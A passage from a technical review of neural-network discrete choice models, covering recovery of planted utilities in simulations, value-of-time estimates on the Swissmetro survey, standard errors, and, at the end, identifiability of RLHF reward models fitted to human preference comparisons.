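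The team simulated 10,000 people who each chose ten times among four options. Each person had four traits, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If $s$ is the sum of a person's traits, the true constants in the utility function were $e^s$, $s^2$ and minus the logarithm of the traits' product for three of the options, and zero for the remaining one. Each option also had one attribute with a coefficient of −1.

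The constants must have been smaller than these formulas imply. As printed, the first formula gives an average of 8.7, which would make many choices nearly certain. But the models' NLL on new choices was about 1.34, close to the 1.39 that results from giving all four options equal probability. The published plots also show constants between 0 and 1, so the team probably rescaled them to that range.

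To test recovery, the team simulated another 2,000 people and compared each person's estimated constants with the true ones.

| | Average error, training people | Average error, new people | NLL, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.038 | 0.037 | 1.343 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.044 | 0.043 | 1.344 |
| Random intercept | 0.289 | 0.112 | 1.349 |

The random-intercept model has no estimate of a new person's constants, so the team used the estimated population mean for everyone. Its error of 0.112 is roughly the error from ignoring individual differences. The neural network's error is about two thirds lower for people outside its training data, even though the NLL improves by only 0.006.

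The paper attributes the random-intercept model's failure to its assumption that the constants are normally distributed. The planted constants are skewed, and the fitted normal distributions do not match them. For people in the training data, the model's individual constants were even further from the truth than the population mean would have been. But the normality assumption can't explain the failure on new people. Even with a distribution of the right shape, the model would give every new person the same mean, because it ignores the four traits that determine the constants. A fairer comparison would use a random-intercept model in which the mean depends on the traits and only the remainder is random.

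The learned models also have a weakness that this experiment could not reveal. They assume that two people with identical traits have identical constants, which was always true in the simulation. If people also had a personal preference unrelated to their traits, the learned function would give the average for people like them, and each person's difference from that average would end up in the noise. The simulation also used the models' additive structure, although not the exact form of the networks or trees that had to learn the three curves.

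A model can also have a low average error but get the distribution of preferences wrong. For two of the three options, the network's constants were more concentrated around the mean than the true ones. The trees had slightly larger errors for individuals, but their constants matched the true distribution more closely. An analyst who wants to know how many people strongly prefer the train might therefore choose the trees.

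### Systematic variation mistaken for random variation

Random terms can also absorb differences that observed traits would explain. Han and colleagues tested this in the 2020 version of their experiment, in which two people with the same traits had exactly the same time coefficient, so the random spread in the planted tastes was zero.

The team fitted logit models that left out some of the true formula's interactions between traits. They then added random variation to the time coefficient, using a normal distribution whose mean depended on the same traits and interactions.

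| | NLL, test | Accuracy, test | Coefficient error (MAPE) | Estimated random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, no interactions | 0.546 | 72.2% | 63% | – |
| The same, random time coefficient | 0.528 | 72.4% | 64% | 0.053 |
| Logit, one interaction | 0.547 | 72.4% | 52% | – |
| The same, random time coefficient | 0.528 | 72.3% | 61% | 0.050 |
| TasteNet-MNL | 0.466 | 78.6% | 15% | – |
| Correctly specified logit | 0.460 | 78.5% | 11% | – |

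Both random-coefficient models found a statistically significant spread where there was none. A standard deviation of 0.053 per minute is 3.17 dollars an hour in the value of time, and an analyst would probably report, wrongly, that people with the same income and job differ by about that much. The estimate is also too large to be a correct measure of the missing interactions, since leaving them out caused a typical error of only 1.80 dollars an hour in the plain logit's values of time.

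The random coefficient improves the NLL because it makes the model less confident. Suppose the formula's time coefficient is wrong by 0.03 for some person. On a trip where the options differ by 50 minutes, the utility difference is wrong by 1.5, enough to turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.82. Averaging over a spread of coefficients pulls extreme probabilities towards one half, which reduces the penalty when the model is wrong. Accuracy hardly changes, because a symmetric spread around the mean does not alter which of two options is more probable. The average coefficient for each kind of person is slightly worse than before by this measure of error.

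The distinction matters for forecasts. If employers introduce flexible schedules, the true values of time in this population will change predictably for each group. A model that treats part of the variation in these values as random will apply the same unexplained spread before and after the change. Han and colleagues recommend first using a flexible function to capture as much as possible of the variation that traits can explain. Any random spread that remains is better evidence of unobserved differences, though it could still come from a trait that the survey did not record.

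### When different mixtures fit equally well

Instead of a continuous spread of tastes, the population may contain a few hidden groups. A mixture of logits, also called a latent-class logit, gives each group its own coefficients and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$P(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \frac{\exp(V_{ik})}{\sum_j \exp(V_{jk})}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$ and $V_{ik}$ is the utility of option $i$ for that group. A random-coefficient logit has the same structure with a continuous distribution of groups. Such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the choice probabilities of any random utility model, so a good fit is weak evidence that the estimated groups exist.

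Suppose two trains differ only in how crowded they are. Half of the passengers like company and take the busier train with probability 0.88. The other half like quiet and take it with probability 0.12. Overall, the busier train gets 50 percent of passengers, however large or small the difference in crowding. It would also get 50 percent in a population that did not care about crowding. If each passenger chooses only once, no sample is large enough to tell the two populations apart.

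Narrow variation in the data causes a similar problem. Suppose half of commuters ignore travel time and the other half lose 0.1 units of utility per minute. If a train is 20 minutes faster than the car and otherwise equal, the two groups take it with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88, or 0.69 on average. The average would also be 0.69 if every commuter lost 0.04 units per minute. But if the train were 60 minutes faster, the average would be 0.75 in the mixed population and 0.92 in the uniform one, so a survey with more varied trips could distinguish them.

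Wider variation in an attribute can identify the whole distribution of tastes. Let $\Lambda$ be the logistic function, $\alpha$ a constant that is the same for everybody, and $x$ the difference between the options in an attribute whose coefficient $\beta$ varies between people independently of $x$. The choice probability and its $k$-th derivative at $x = 0$ are

$$P(x) = \mathrm{E}\big[\Lambda(\alpha + \beta x)\big] \qquad\qquad P^{(k)}(0) = \Lambda^{(k)}(\alpha)\,\mathrm{E}\big[\beta^k\big]$$

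The slope of the curve at zero gives the average coefficient, the second derivative gives the average squared coefficient, and so on. If $\beta$ is bounded and none of the derivatives of $\Lambda$ at $\alpha$ is zero, these averages determine the distribution of $\beta$. The attribute must vary continuously around zero, but it need not take extreme values. Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for random-coefficient logits in 2012.

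The crowded trains example violates one of the conditions. It has no constant, so $\alpha$ is zero. Every even derivative of $\Lambda$ is zero at 0, so the curve contains no information about the average of $\beta^2$.

Even when the conditions hold, choice probabilities can carry little information about how people differ. For example, if every commuter has a train constant of −0.65 and a time coefficient of −0.045, the probability of taking a train that is 20 minutes slower at the same fare is 17.5 percent. If the time coefficient instead varies between people around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (almost half the mean), the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

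Repeated choices provide a much stronger signal. If the train passengers choose twice, those with strong tastes make the same choice both times 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for passengers who do not care. Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes proved in 2009 that if all the people in a group answer the same questions independently and with the same probabilities, three yes-or-no choices per person are enough to identify two groups, and seven are enough to identify eight. The result holds for almost all parameter values, though the names of the groups remain arbitrary.

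Guarantees about networks for mixtures usually don't cover recovery of the true groups. *Neural-Network Mixed Logit Choice Model* represents a mixture as an equally weighted average over $N$ types of consumer. It proves that the error in the choice probabilities falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that its training method approaches the best solution of a penalised fitting problem. But if several mixtures give the same probabilities, the penalty may select one of them for reasons unrelated to the true groups.

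### Recovered utilities for a curve and for two classes

*Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (Aouad and Désir, 2022) presents RUMnet, a network that learns both the utility function and unobserved characteristics. Small networks generate $K$ versions of a product's unobserved attributes and $K$ versions of a customer's. Another network computes the utility for each combination, and the model averages the resulting choice probabilities with equal weights. The paper notes that even simple mixtures of logits are not identifiable in general, but an appendix still compares the learned utilities with planted ones.

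In each simulation, 10,000 customers chose from ten products drawn at random from a list of 50. For the first comparison, the true utility function contained two product attributes, their squares and their interaction, plus a constant for each of the 50 products. Neither the simulation nor the fitted network included hidden groups. The network had two hidden layers of five units and was not given the squared terms, so it had to learn the curve. On new data, regressing its utilities on the true ones gave an $R^2$ of 0.98 and a slope of 1.11. The network recovered the shape of the utility function well but exaggerated utility differences by about 11 percent.

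For the second comparison, Aouad and Désir simulated two classes of customers, with shares of 30 and 70 percent and different linear utilities. They fitted a RUMnet with linear utilities and $K = 2$. Because the labels of the learned classes are arbitrary, they plotted each learned utility against each true one to find which pairs matched. Two pairs fell close to a line, with $R^2$ values of 0.87 and 0.99, but the slopes were 1.28 and 0.56. The model recovered much of what each class prefers but estimated the strength of those preferences poorly.

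According to the paper, the equal weights may be to blame, since the fitted model cannot represent a 30/70 split. The data may also contribute. The planted coefficients lie between −50 and 50, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.3, so a customer's best product usually has a much higher utility than the next best. Halving all the utilities would leave most choices almost certain, so the data contain little information about scale. A test with noisier choices, and with class shares estimated rather than fixed, would show more clearly whether the method can recover both the groups and their sizes.

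The prediction scores also distinguished the two kinds of variation. When the truth was a curve, a larger network improved the likelihood on new choices, but adding hidden classes did little. When the truth was two classes, adding hidden classes helped and a larger network did not. This suggests that an analyst can check a random spread like the one in Han and colleagues' experiment by making the systematic part more flexible and seeing whether the random part still improves predictions.

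### Eight hidden segments in judgements about aid

AllotNet, which Nowak published in November 2026, is a much larger test of hidden groups. It models how people decide who should receive humanitarian aid when there is not enough for everyone. The simulated population had eight hidden segments, each with its own weights on seven ethical criteria, and produced about 98 million usable choices. Nowak also built in cultural differences between five regions and a bias towards people's own group, concentrated in a minority of the population.

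The model has eight sets of linear coefficients, called experts, and a gate, a small network that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given participant. The utility of option $a$ is

$$u_a = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k(c)\,(x_a \cdot B_k) + \text{a small learned correction}$$

where $x_a$ describes the option, $B_k$ holds the coefficients of expert $k$, and $g_k(c)$ is the gate's weight for a participant with context $c$. The generator was very similar. It also had eight groups with linear weights on the same criteria, and it added extreme-value noise to the utilities. Separate rules governed when a simulated person refused to choose or split the budget.

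AllotNet averages utilities, whereas a latent-class logit averages choice probabilities. As a result, the experts' coefficients are less certain than the participants' combined coefficients. Suppose two experts have coefficients of −0.04 and −0.06, and the gate gives them weights of 0.80 and 0.20, so the combined coefficient is −0.044. Experts with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.07 and weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give the same result. If the gate moves every participant's weights halfway towards 0.50, the second pair of experts matches the first for everyone, and the choices cannot show which pair is correct. A penalty on large coefficients favours the first pair because it is less extreme.

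The average weights in the population do not have this ambiguity, and AllotNet recovered them almost perfectly. It ranked all seven criteria in the correct order. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was 0.997. Within each of the five regions it was at least 0.995, and the lowest rank correlation, 0.964, corresponds to swapping two neighbouring criteria. These results are reassuring about the software but not very surprising, given 98 million choices from a generator so close to the model.

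Recovery of the segments was only partial. Nowak measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which considers all pairs of participants and counts how often two groupings agree that a pair belongs together or apart. It then corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. With two equally large groups, sorting 90 percent of people correctly gives an agreement of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, compared with 0.50 by chance, so the index is 0.64. AllotNet scored 0.671, well above the pass mark of 0.25. In its learned groups, 83.5 percent of sessions belonged to their group's most common true segment. Most of the errors confused segments within two pairs. Such errors need not distort the population averages, which depend on the combined weights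 rather than on each person's assignment.

Segments in the simulation differed in their moral weights, in how carefully people answered and in how often they skipped questions. The gate's inputs included response times and the share of skipped choices, so it could identify some segments from how participants behaved during the survey. In a real study, people with different moral views may not differ in those ways. The training loss also scores each choice separately, so the model does not directly use the pattern of a person's repeated choices, the strongest evidence about hidden groups in the train example. Nowak gave the model eight experts for eight segments, so the test did not cover a wrong number of groups.

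All sixteen checks Nowak specified in advance passed, but according to the paper, two are weaker than their titles suggest. One compares how well the model's coefficients match the true values when estimated from two different groups of sessions. Its title implies that the first group does better, but the check allows it to do slightly worse, and the measured difference was within that tolerance. The other measures the share of simulated participants who finished the survey, which describes the simulation more than the model. That share missed the design target but fell within the wider range Nowak had set for passing.

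Nowak has not trained AllotNet on real judgements. When the paper was written, the survey had collected 206 responses from 12 people, all during internal testing.

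## From simulated choices to real ones

A planner needs estimates from real choices, where nobody knows the true utility function. Han et al. and Sifringer et al. both moved from simulations to Swissmetro, a survey in which 1,192 Swiss travellers each answered nine questions about choosing between the train, the car and a proposed underground magnetic line. Both hybrid models predicted the answers better than logit models did. But as prediction improved, the estimated value of time rose in one study and fell in the other.

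### TasteNet-MNL on Swissmetro

Han and colleagues compared TasteNet-MNL with three logit models. MNL-A assigns each mode a single value of time, MNL-B lets that value vary with age, income and trip purpose, and MNL-C includes every pairing of a trait with an attribute. The values of time below are averages over the survey, in francs an hour.

| | NLL, test | Accuracy, test | Train | Swissmetro | Car |
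|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNL-A | 0.755 | 66.0% | 80 | 84 | 61 |
| MNL-B | 0.720 | 67.8% | 103 | 91 | 75 |
| MNL-C | 0.698 | 67.8% | 111 | 90 | 81 |
| TasteNet-MNL | 0.645 | 70.3% | 140 | 106 | 101 |

In Han and colleagues' simulation, the network predicted choices as well as the true utility function and also recovered the values of time. They therefore attribute its better predictions on the survey to what they "trust" are "more accurate taste estimates for individuals".

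The argument also requires the process behind the survey answers to resemble the one that generated the simulated choices in whatever made accurate prediction a sign of accurate recovery. That includes the form of utility, the noise and its scale, the range of traits and attributes, and the absence of important omitted variables.

### L-MNL on the same survey

Sifringer and colleagues report a value of time of 0.52 for a plain logit and 0.94 for their best L-MNL. They divide the cost coefficient, which is per hundred francs, by the time coefficient, which is per hundred minutes, so these figures are in minutes per franc. The value of time is usually defined as the inverse, which falls from 1.93 francs a minute (116 an hour) for the logit to 1.06 francs a minute (64 an hour) for the L-MNL.

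| | NLL, test | Cost | Time | Value of time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.80 | −0.70 | −1.34 | 116 |
| Logit with all variables | 0.73 | −1.06 | −1.33 | 75 |
| L-MNL, nine coefficients in the formula | 0.66 | −1.38 | −1.56 | 68 |
| L-MNL, three coefficients in the formula | 0.61 | −1.67 | −1.77 | 64 |

The two studies probably disagree because of the cost coefficient. Han and colleagues fixed it at −1, presumably per hundred francs, since at −1 per franc a ten-franc difference would multiply the odds between two options by 22,000. When noise accounts for less of the choices in a model, all its coefficients tend to grow. In Sifringer and colleagues' models, the cost coefficient more than doubles. If the cost coefficient is fixed, only the others can grow, and the analyst reads their growth as a higher value of time.

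The numbers fit this explanation well. Sifringer and colleagues' time coefficient goes from −1.34 to −1.77, and Han and colleagues' average for the Swissmetro line goes from −1.40 to −1.76. The time coefficients in the two studies are nearly the same, but what they are divided by differs. The average time coefficients are 17 to 26 percent larger in magnitude in TasteNet-MNL than in MNL-C, and the coefficient on the interval between trains is 25 percent larger, which is roughly what a change in scale alone would produce.

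Wang, Sun and colleagues refitted TasteNet to Swissmetro with a learned cost coefficient. The median value of time was 74 francs an hour, compared with 92 in their plain logit. The 74 francs are not directly comparable with Han and colleagues' figures, because a few very high values affect a median less than an average. But the network's estimate is now below the logit's instead of above it. The true cost coefficient in the simulation was −1, so that test could not have revealed this problem.

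### Choosing between 64 and 116 francs

Suppose a new line would save a million hours of travel a year and cost 90 million francs a year. The time savings alone would justify the line if an hour is valued at 116 francs, but not if it is valued at 64.

Sifringer and colleagues argue for the lower value partly because other models with higher likelihoods give estimates closer to it. A cross-nested logit, which allows correlated noise among similar options, gives about 102 francs. A model with random tastes fits better and gives about 83. The refitted TasteNet's 74 francs are consistent with this trend, as are the 73 francs that Wang, Sun and colleagues obtained from TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic data tables. Agreement among such different models suggests that 116 francs is too high.

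The estimate of 64 francs an hour may still be wrong. The hybrid whose formula and network share variables gives 77 francs, close to the others, even though the overlap makes its coefficients arbitrary. Mitra predicts Swissmetro choices better than any of these models, but the earlier audit put its median value of time at 0.30 francs an hour, so choosing the model that predicts best would give an absurd answer. Even the plain logit's estimate depends on the sample and the other variables in the formula. The three papers that fit one to this survey get 116, 92 and 80 francs. Researchers can use the survey to rank all these models by likelihood, but it contains no observed value of time to check their estimates against.

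### Nine answers from each person

In Han and colleagues' simulation, each choice came from a different person. But they split the Swissmetro observations at random, so nearly every respondent appears in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can therefore gain test accuracy by learning the habits of individual respondents.

When Wang, Sun and colleagues split the answers at random, Mitra's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the logit's. When they kept each respondent's answers together, so that the test contained only new people, the lead fell to 5 points. TasteNet led the logit by 6.6 points with the random split, but they did not repeat the second test for it, so it is unknown how much of that lead would remain.

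TasteNet-MNL could easily learn such habits. The eight traits in the survey form 5,760 possible combinations, almost five for every respondent, so many respondents probably have a combination that no one else shares. The simulation, by contrast, had 10,000 training choices and described people by four groups and one continuous trait. L-MNL's network also uses the cantons where the trip starts and ends, which makes people even easier to tell apart.

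This can help in estimating the value of time. If the network learns how much a person favours the train, the time and cost coefficients depend more on differences between that person's nine questions. The survey's designers chose those differences, so they are less likely to be confounded with wealth or habit. But nine answers provide little information about one person, and a network that learns from them will also fit some of their noise.

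The simulated people's tastes also depended only on their traits, and no unrecorded circumstance affected both their trips and their choices. Yun and colleagues point out that a variable can be strongly associated with mode choice and still have little effect when a planner changes it, if an unmeasured common cause produced the association. In the Swissmetro survey, nobody had ridden the proposed line, so a model could perfectly recover the utility function behind the answers and still be wrong about what travellers would do if the line were built.

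### Planted utilities for real travellers

A semi-synthetic test makes the simulation more realistic by keeping the real travellers and trips and replacing only their choices. Sifringer and colleagues took the explanatory variables from Swissmetro and planted a time coefficient of −1 and a cost coefficient of −2. They then added strongly nonlinear terms. The train's systematic utility, for example, was

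$$V_{train} = -TT - 2\,TC + DEST^3 \cdot AGE - \sqrt{AGE}\cdot ORIGIN$$

where $TT$ and $TC$ are travel time and cost, and $DEST$ and $ORIGIN$ are the codes of the cantons.

| | Time | Cost | Value of time, francs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| L-MNL | −1.01 | −1.99 | 0.51 |
| Logit, all relevant variables in linear form | −0.65 | −1.63 | 0.40 |
| Logit, time and cost only | −0.25 | −0.70 | 0.36 |

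L-MNL recovers both coefficients to within 1 percent. This test provides better evidence than a fully artificial one because the times and costs have their real ranges and relationships with age, income and place. If the network's inputs had predicted travel time too well for L-MNL to estimate the time coefficient, the test could have exposed the problem.

The choices are still artificial. Time and cost affect utility linearly, the network has every variable it needs, and the noise has the distribution that the logit assumes. Sifringer and colleagues take the result as a sign that strong nonlinearities also distort the plain logit's value of time on the real answers. But on the artificial choices, the logit's value of time is 20 percent below the truth and also below L-MNL's, while on the real answers it is almost twice L-MNL's. If L-MNL's estimate for the real travellers is right, the logit's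 error there is in the opposite direction and has a different cause from the one built into the artificial choices.

### Checks that need no known truth

The simplest check is to retrain a network from new starting weights. According to Han and colleagues, Wang, Wang and Zhao found that plain networks often fail this check. Individual training runs produced the negative and infinite values of time mentioned earlier, and the probability of choosing an option could rise with its cost. Wang, Wang and Zhao considered the results reasonable only when averaged over many runs or over the population. A planner who wants to know how part-time workers would respond to a fare rise can't rely on a population average.

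TasteNet-MNL passes this check on Swissmetro. Over 100 runs, its average value of time for the train was 143 francs an hour, with a standard deviation of 11. L-MNL passes a similar check on network size, as its ratio stays stable from 10 to 200 hidden units. But the two models are stable around very different values. If runs disagree, the choices or the training method have not determined the answer. Runs can also agree and all be wrong if they share an error, such as a cost coefficient fixed at the wrong value.

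Han and colleagues also recommend comparing a network's elasticities with those of a logit to find implausible behaviour. When the Swissmetro line becomes 1 percent slower, its predicted share falls by 0.44 percent in TasteNet-MNL and by 0.41 to 0.45 percent in the three logits. The comparison would reveal a wildly implausible elasticity, but it hardly distinguishes TasteNet-MNL from MNL-A, even though their average time coefficients for that line differ by 26 percent. An elasticity also depends on $1 - P$, which can offset a larger coefficient.

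In a more informative check, the analyst keeps the real respondents and their trips, generates new choices from the fitted model, and refits the model to those choices from scratch. The fitted utility function is the ground truth for the new choices, so the analyst can measure how well the method recovers it from a survey of this size and design. In Han and colleagues' simulation, one coefficient had a true value of −0.20, but its estimates averaged −0.145 across runs. If the shrinkage were proportional, refitting to choices simulated from −0.145 would give about −0.105, so the analyst would detect the bias without knowing the true value.

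Two competing models can be tested against each other in the same way. An analyst could generate Swissmetro answers from the plain logit, which puts the value of time at 116 francs, and fit L-MNL to them. If L-MNL returned about 116, that would show that it doesn't give a low estimate regardless of the true value. The analyst would then generate answers from the L-MNL fitted to the real data, which puts the value at 64 francs, and fit the plain logit to those. If the logit returned about 116, L-MNL's utility function would account for both models' estimates on the real data, while the logit's would account for only its own. Neither team reports this experiment.

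Such simulations still assume that one of the fitted models is true. The analyst should also simulate choices from utility functions that the hybrid model was not built for. For TasteNet-MNL, these could include a cost coefficient other than −1, a dislike of delay that levels off on long trips, and personal tastes that are unrelated to the recorded traits and persist through all nine of a person's answers. If the estimated value of time remains accurate in all these cases, the analyst doesn't need to know which is closest to reality, but if it is inaccurate in one, the analyst knows which assumption to investigate.

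### What sign constraints contribute

A hybrid model can rule out implausible results in advance. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Mode Choice Analysis*, Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo trained networks on the Swissmetro dataset. They also generated pairs of artificial trips that differed only in the time or cost of one mode, and penalised the network during training whenever a longer time or higher cost raised that mode's predicted probability or lowered another mode's.

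Without the penalty, the most accurate network predicted that raising the cost of the train beyond about 150 francs would lead fewer travellers to drive. With the penalty, that network satisfied 17 of 18 constraints, and its test accuracy fell from 69.2 to 67.1 percent. A second network, in which each mode's utility depends only on its own time and cost, satisfied all 18, and its accuracy fell from 67.7 to 65.6 percent.

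The training data suggest that the second network lost accuracy because training failed to find a better solution, not because realistic behaviour requires a worse fit. With the penalty, the network had a total negative log-likelihood of 3,577, compared with 3,508 for a plain logit whose coefficients all had the required signs. A network of this kind should be able to reproduce the logit's straight lines almost exactly, so a better solution that met every constraint was available.

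A correct constraint can improve recovery, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the true time coefficient is −0.045 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.045. About 16 percent of estimates will be positive. Replacing those with zero moves each of them closer to the truth and reduces the overall root mean squared error by 13 percent. The other 84 percent don't change. The analyst also loses a warning, because a positive estimate would have shown that the data contain little information about travel time. A correct sign is no longer evidence that the model has learned anything, since the constraint guarantees it.

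Models that satisfy the same constraint can still give very different values of time. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' London data, a plain logit, a refitted TasteNet and a logit with an extra term for Mitra's predictions all reduced an option's probability when its cost rose, in every case tested. Their values of time for public transport were 19.8, 8.3 and 6.6 pounds an hour, respectively. When the extra term used TabPFN's predictions on Swissmetro, the cost coefficient stopped at its limit of zero in nine of ten resamples. The constraint prevented a negative value of time, but the value of time is undefined when the cost coefficient is zero.

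Stronger economic assumptions can narrow the possibilities further. *An economically-consistent discrete choice model with flexible utility specification* (2024) proposes a network that follows random utility theory and treats money as fungible, so a euro counts the same whichever option the traveller spends it on. This restricts the sizes of the cost effects as well as their signs. The assumption would be wrong for a commuter whose employer pays for train tickets but not for petrol. The model fitted better than logits on simulated choices and on Swissmetro, but a better fit doesn't show whether the assumption made the recovered values more accurate. A direct test would fit the same network, with and without the restriction, to choices simulated from a known utility function and compare the errors in the recovered values. Han and colleagues' simulation can't be used to test the effect of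 sign constraints in this way, because every version of TasteNet they tried had one.

### Standard errors when part of the model is learned

An analyst also needs to know how uncertain a value of time is. For L-MNL, Sifringer and colleagues compute standard errors from the Hessian, the matrix of the log-likelihood's second derivatives. They do this only for the coefficients in the formula, because including the network's weights would make the calculation too large. This approach treats the learned function as if it were known, and they warn that such intervals can have the wrong coverage.

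When the learned function is estimated from the same data as the travel time coefficient, only the variation in travel time that the network's inputs cannot predict helps to estimate that coefficient. The Hessian calculation counts all the variation, so if those inputs predict half of it, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4. A nominal 95 percent interval then contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time, even if the estimate is unbiased. If the inputs predict 80 percent of the variation, coverage falls to 62 percent.

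In Sifringer and colleagues' main simulation, the network's inputs were unrelated to the variables in the formula, so treating the learned function as known did little harm and the tests worked well. On Swissmetro, the network's inputs include the cantons where a trip begins and ends, which must help to predict its time and cost. The reported standard error of the time coefficient falls from 0.051 in the plain logit to 0.039 in the best L-MNL. Adding explanatory variables to a logit normally raises the standard errors, because choices become more predictable and $P(1-P)$ shrinks. The standard error probably falls here because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in what the network learns, which now includes the constants for each mode.

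If we ignore any correlation between the errors in the two coefficients, these standard errors give 95 percent intervals for the value of time of about 99 to 132 francs for the plain logit and 59 to 68 francs for L-MNL. The intervals don't overlap, so at most one of them can contain the true value.

Repeated answers from the same person also make such intervals too narrow. If each person's nine contributions to the slope of the log-likelihood have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 8 \times 0.3}$, or about 1.8, times the usual one. Resampling whole respondents instead of single answers accounts for this correlation.

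Farrell, Liang and Misra show in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* how to include the network's own error. Let $\theta(z)$ be the coefficients of a person with traits $z$, and let $H(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. The analyst trains the network on one part of the data and computes the following for each person in another part:

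$$\psi = H(\hat\theta(z)) + \nabla H(\hat\theta(z))^\top \,\hat\Lambda(z)^{-1}\, d\,(y - \hat P)$$

Here $d$ holds the differences between two options, including a 1 for the constant, and $y - \hat P$ is the prediction error. The matrix $\Lambda(z)$ is the average of $P(1-P)\,dd^\top$ among people with traits $z$, and it measures how informative their choices are. The estimate is the average of $\psi$, and the standard error is the standard deviation of $\psi$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The parts of the data then swap roles so that every choice contributes.

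The second term corrects the network's mistakes. In the earlier example with one attribute and a true coefficient of 0.5, people choose the better option 62.2 percent of the time. Suppose a penalty on large weights has shrunk the network's estimate to 0.4, which implies 59.9 percent. Dividing the gap between these probabilities, 0.0238, by $\hat P(1 - \hat P)$, which is 0.240, gives a correction of 0.099 and a corrected estimate of 0.499. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original one. It becomes negligible in large samples if the network's error shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$, which is much easier to achieve than the usual $N^{-1/2}$.

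The correction is unreliable where choices carry little information. If everyone with certain traits faces nearly the same gap in time and cost, $\Lambda(z)$ is almost impossible to invert, and the formula greatly amplifies noise. This helps explain the very wide intervals Hetzenecker and Osterhaus found. The method also gives a standard error only for an average over people, not for each person's tastes.

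For a single coefficient, as in L-MNL, double machine learning applies the same idea to the partialling-out equation. Its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_n (y_n - P_n)^2\,(x_n - m(z_n))^2}}{\sum_n P_n(1-P_n)\,(x_n - m(z_n))^2}$$

Here $x_n - m(z_n)$ is the part of travel time that the network's inputs cannot predict. The standard error grows when that part is small. If each person gives several answers, the analyst sums the terms $(y_n - P_n)(x_n - m(z_n))$ for each respondent, then squares the sum, and keeps each respondent's answers together when splitting the sample.

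Even a correct standard error covers only the uncertainty within the chosen model. When Wang, Sun and colleagues fitted a plain logit to ten resamples of the Swissmetro training data, the estimated value of time averaged 91.6 francs an hour, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The plain logits in the other two papers, which use different samples and formulas, gave estimates 12 francs below and 24 francs above that average.

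## The same test applied to reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of chatbots also estimate what people value from what people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a network, called a reward model, to these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

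$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\exp(r(x,y)) + \exp(r(x,y'))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-option logit in which the reward serves as systematic utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives it from the same extreme-value noise. An answer that scores 1.1 points higher than its rival should win 75 percent of the time.

In a reward model, a network usually supplies the whole utility function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common design, in which developers replace the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number, the score. As with travel choices, the data determine only differences between scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores can be compared only between answers, or features of answers, that similar comparisons connect.

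Developers train a model to maximise a reward model's score, whereas planners enter a value of time into a cost-benefit calculation. A reward model that predicts preferences well can therefore still do harm if it gives the wrong scores to the unusual answers that training finds.

### Rewards that the same comparisons cannot tell apart

A robot often receives a reward at each step, and people compare whole runs by their total reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited comparisons of this kind can determine about the reward.

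If people compare fragments of any length, including a single step against no step at all, and their noise is logistic with a known scale, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people compare only complete runs from the start, many rewards fit equally well. Let $s$ be the state before a step, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state after it, and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below one. For any function $\Phi$ that has the same value at every starting state, the reward

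$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

gives the same comparisons as $R$. Over a run, each step's added $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s)$, and only the starting value remains, which is the same for every run. This change to a reward is called potential shaping.

For example, one reward gives a robot 10 points for delivering a cup. Another gives it 4 points for picking the cup up, subtracts those 4 points if it drops the cup, and gives 6 points for delivery. Without discounting, both rewards have the same total for every run that ends with the cup delivered or dropped. Complete runs also provide no information about the reward for steps that the robot can never reach.

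Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose three runs are worth 10, 6 and 0 points. A person who never makes mistakes would rank them the same way if they were worth 10, 1 and 0. But a robot choosing between the middle run for certain and an even chance of the best or worst should take the middle run in the first case and gamble in the second. With logistic noise, the person would choose the middle run over the best one about 18 times in 1,000 if it were worth 6 points, and about once in 8,000 if it were worth 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring values from these error rates depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which was also the problem in the Cauchy example.

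### Three robots with a planted reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reported an early systematic test of whether reward models recover the true reward. The team used three simulated tasks with known reward formulas: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They trained an expert policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the true reward and added random actions to produce better and worse runs. They then used the true reward to label which runs were preferred.

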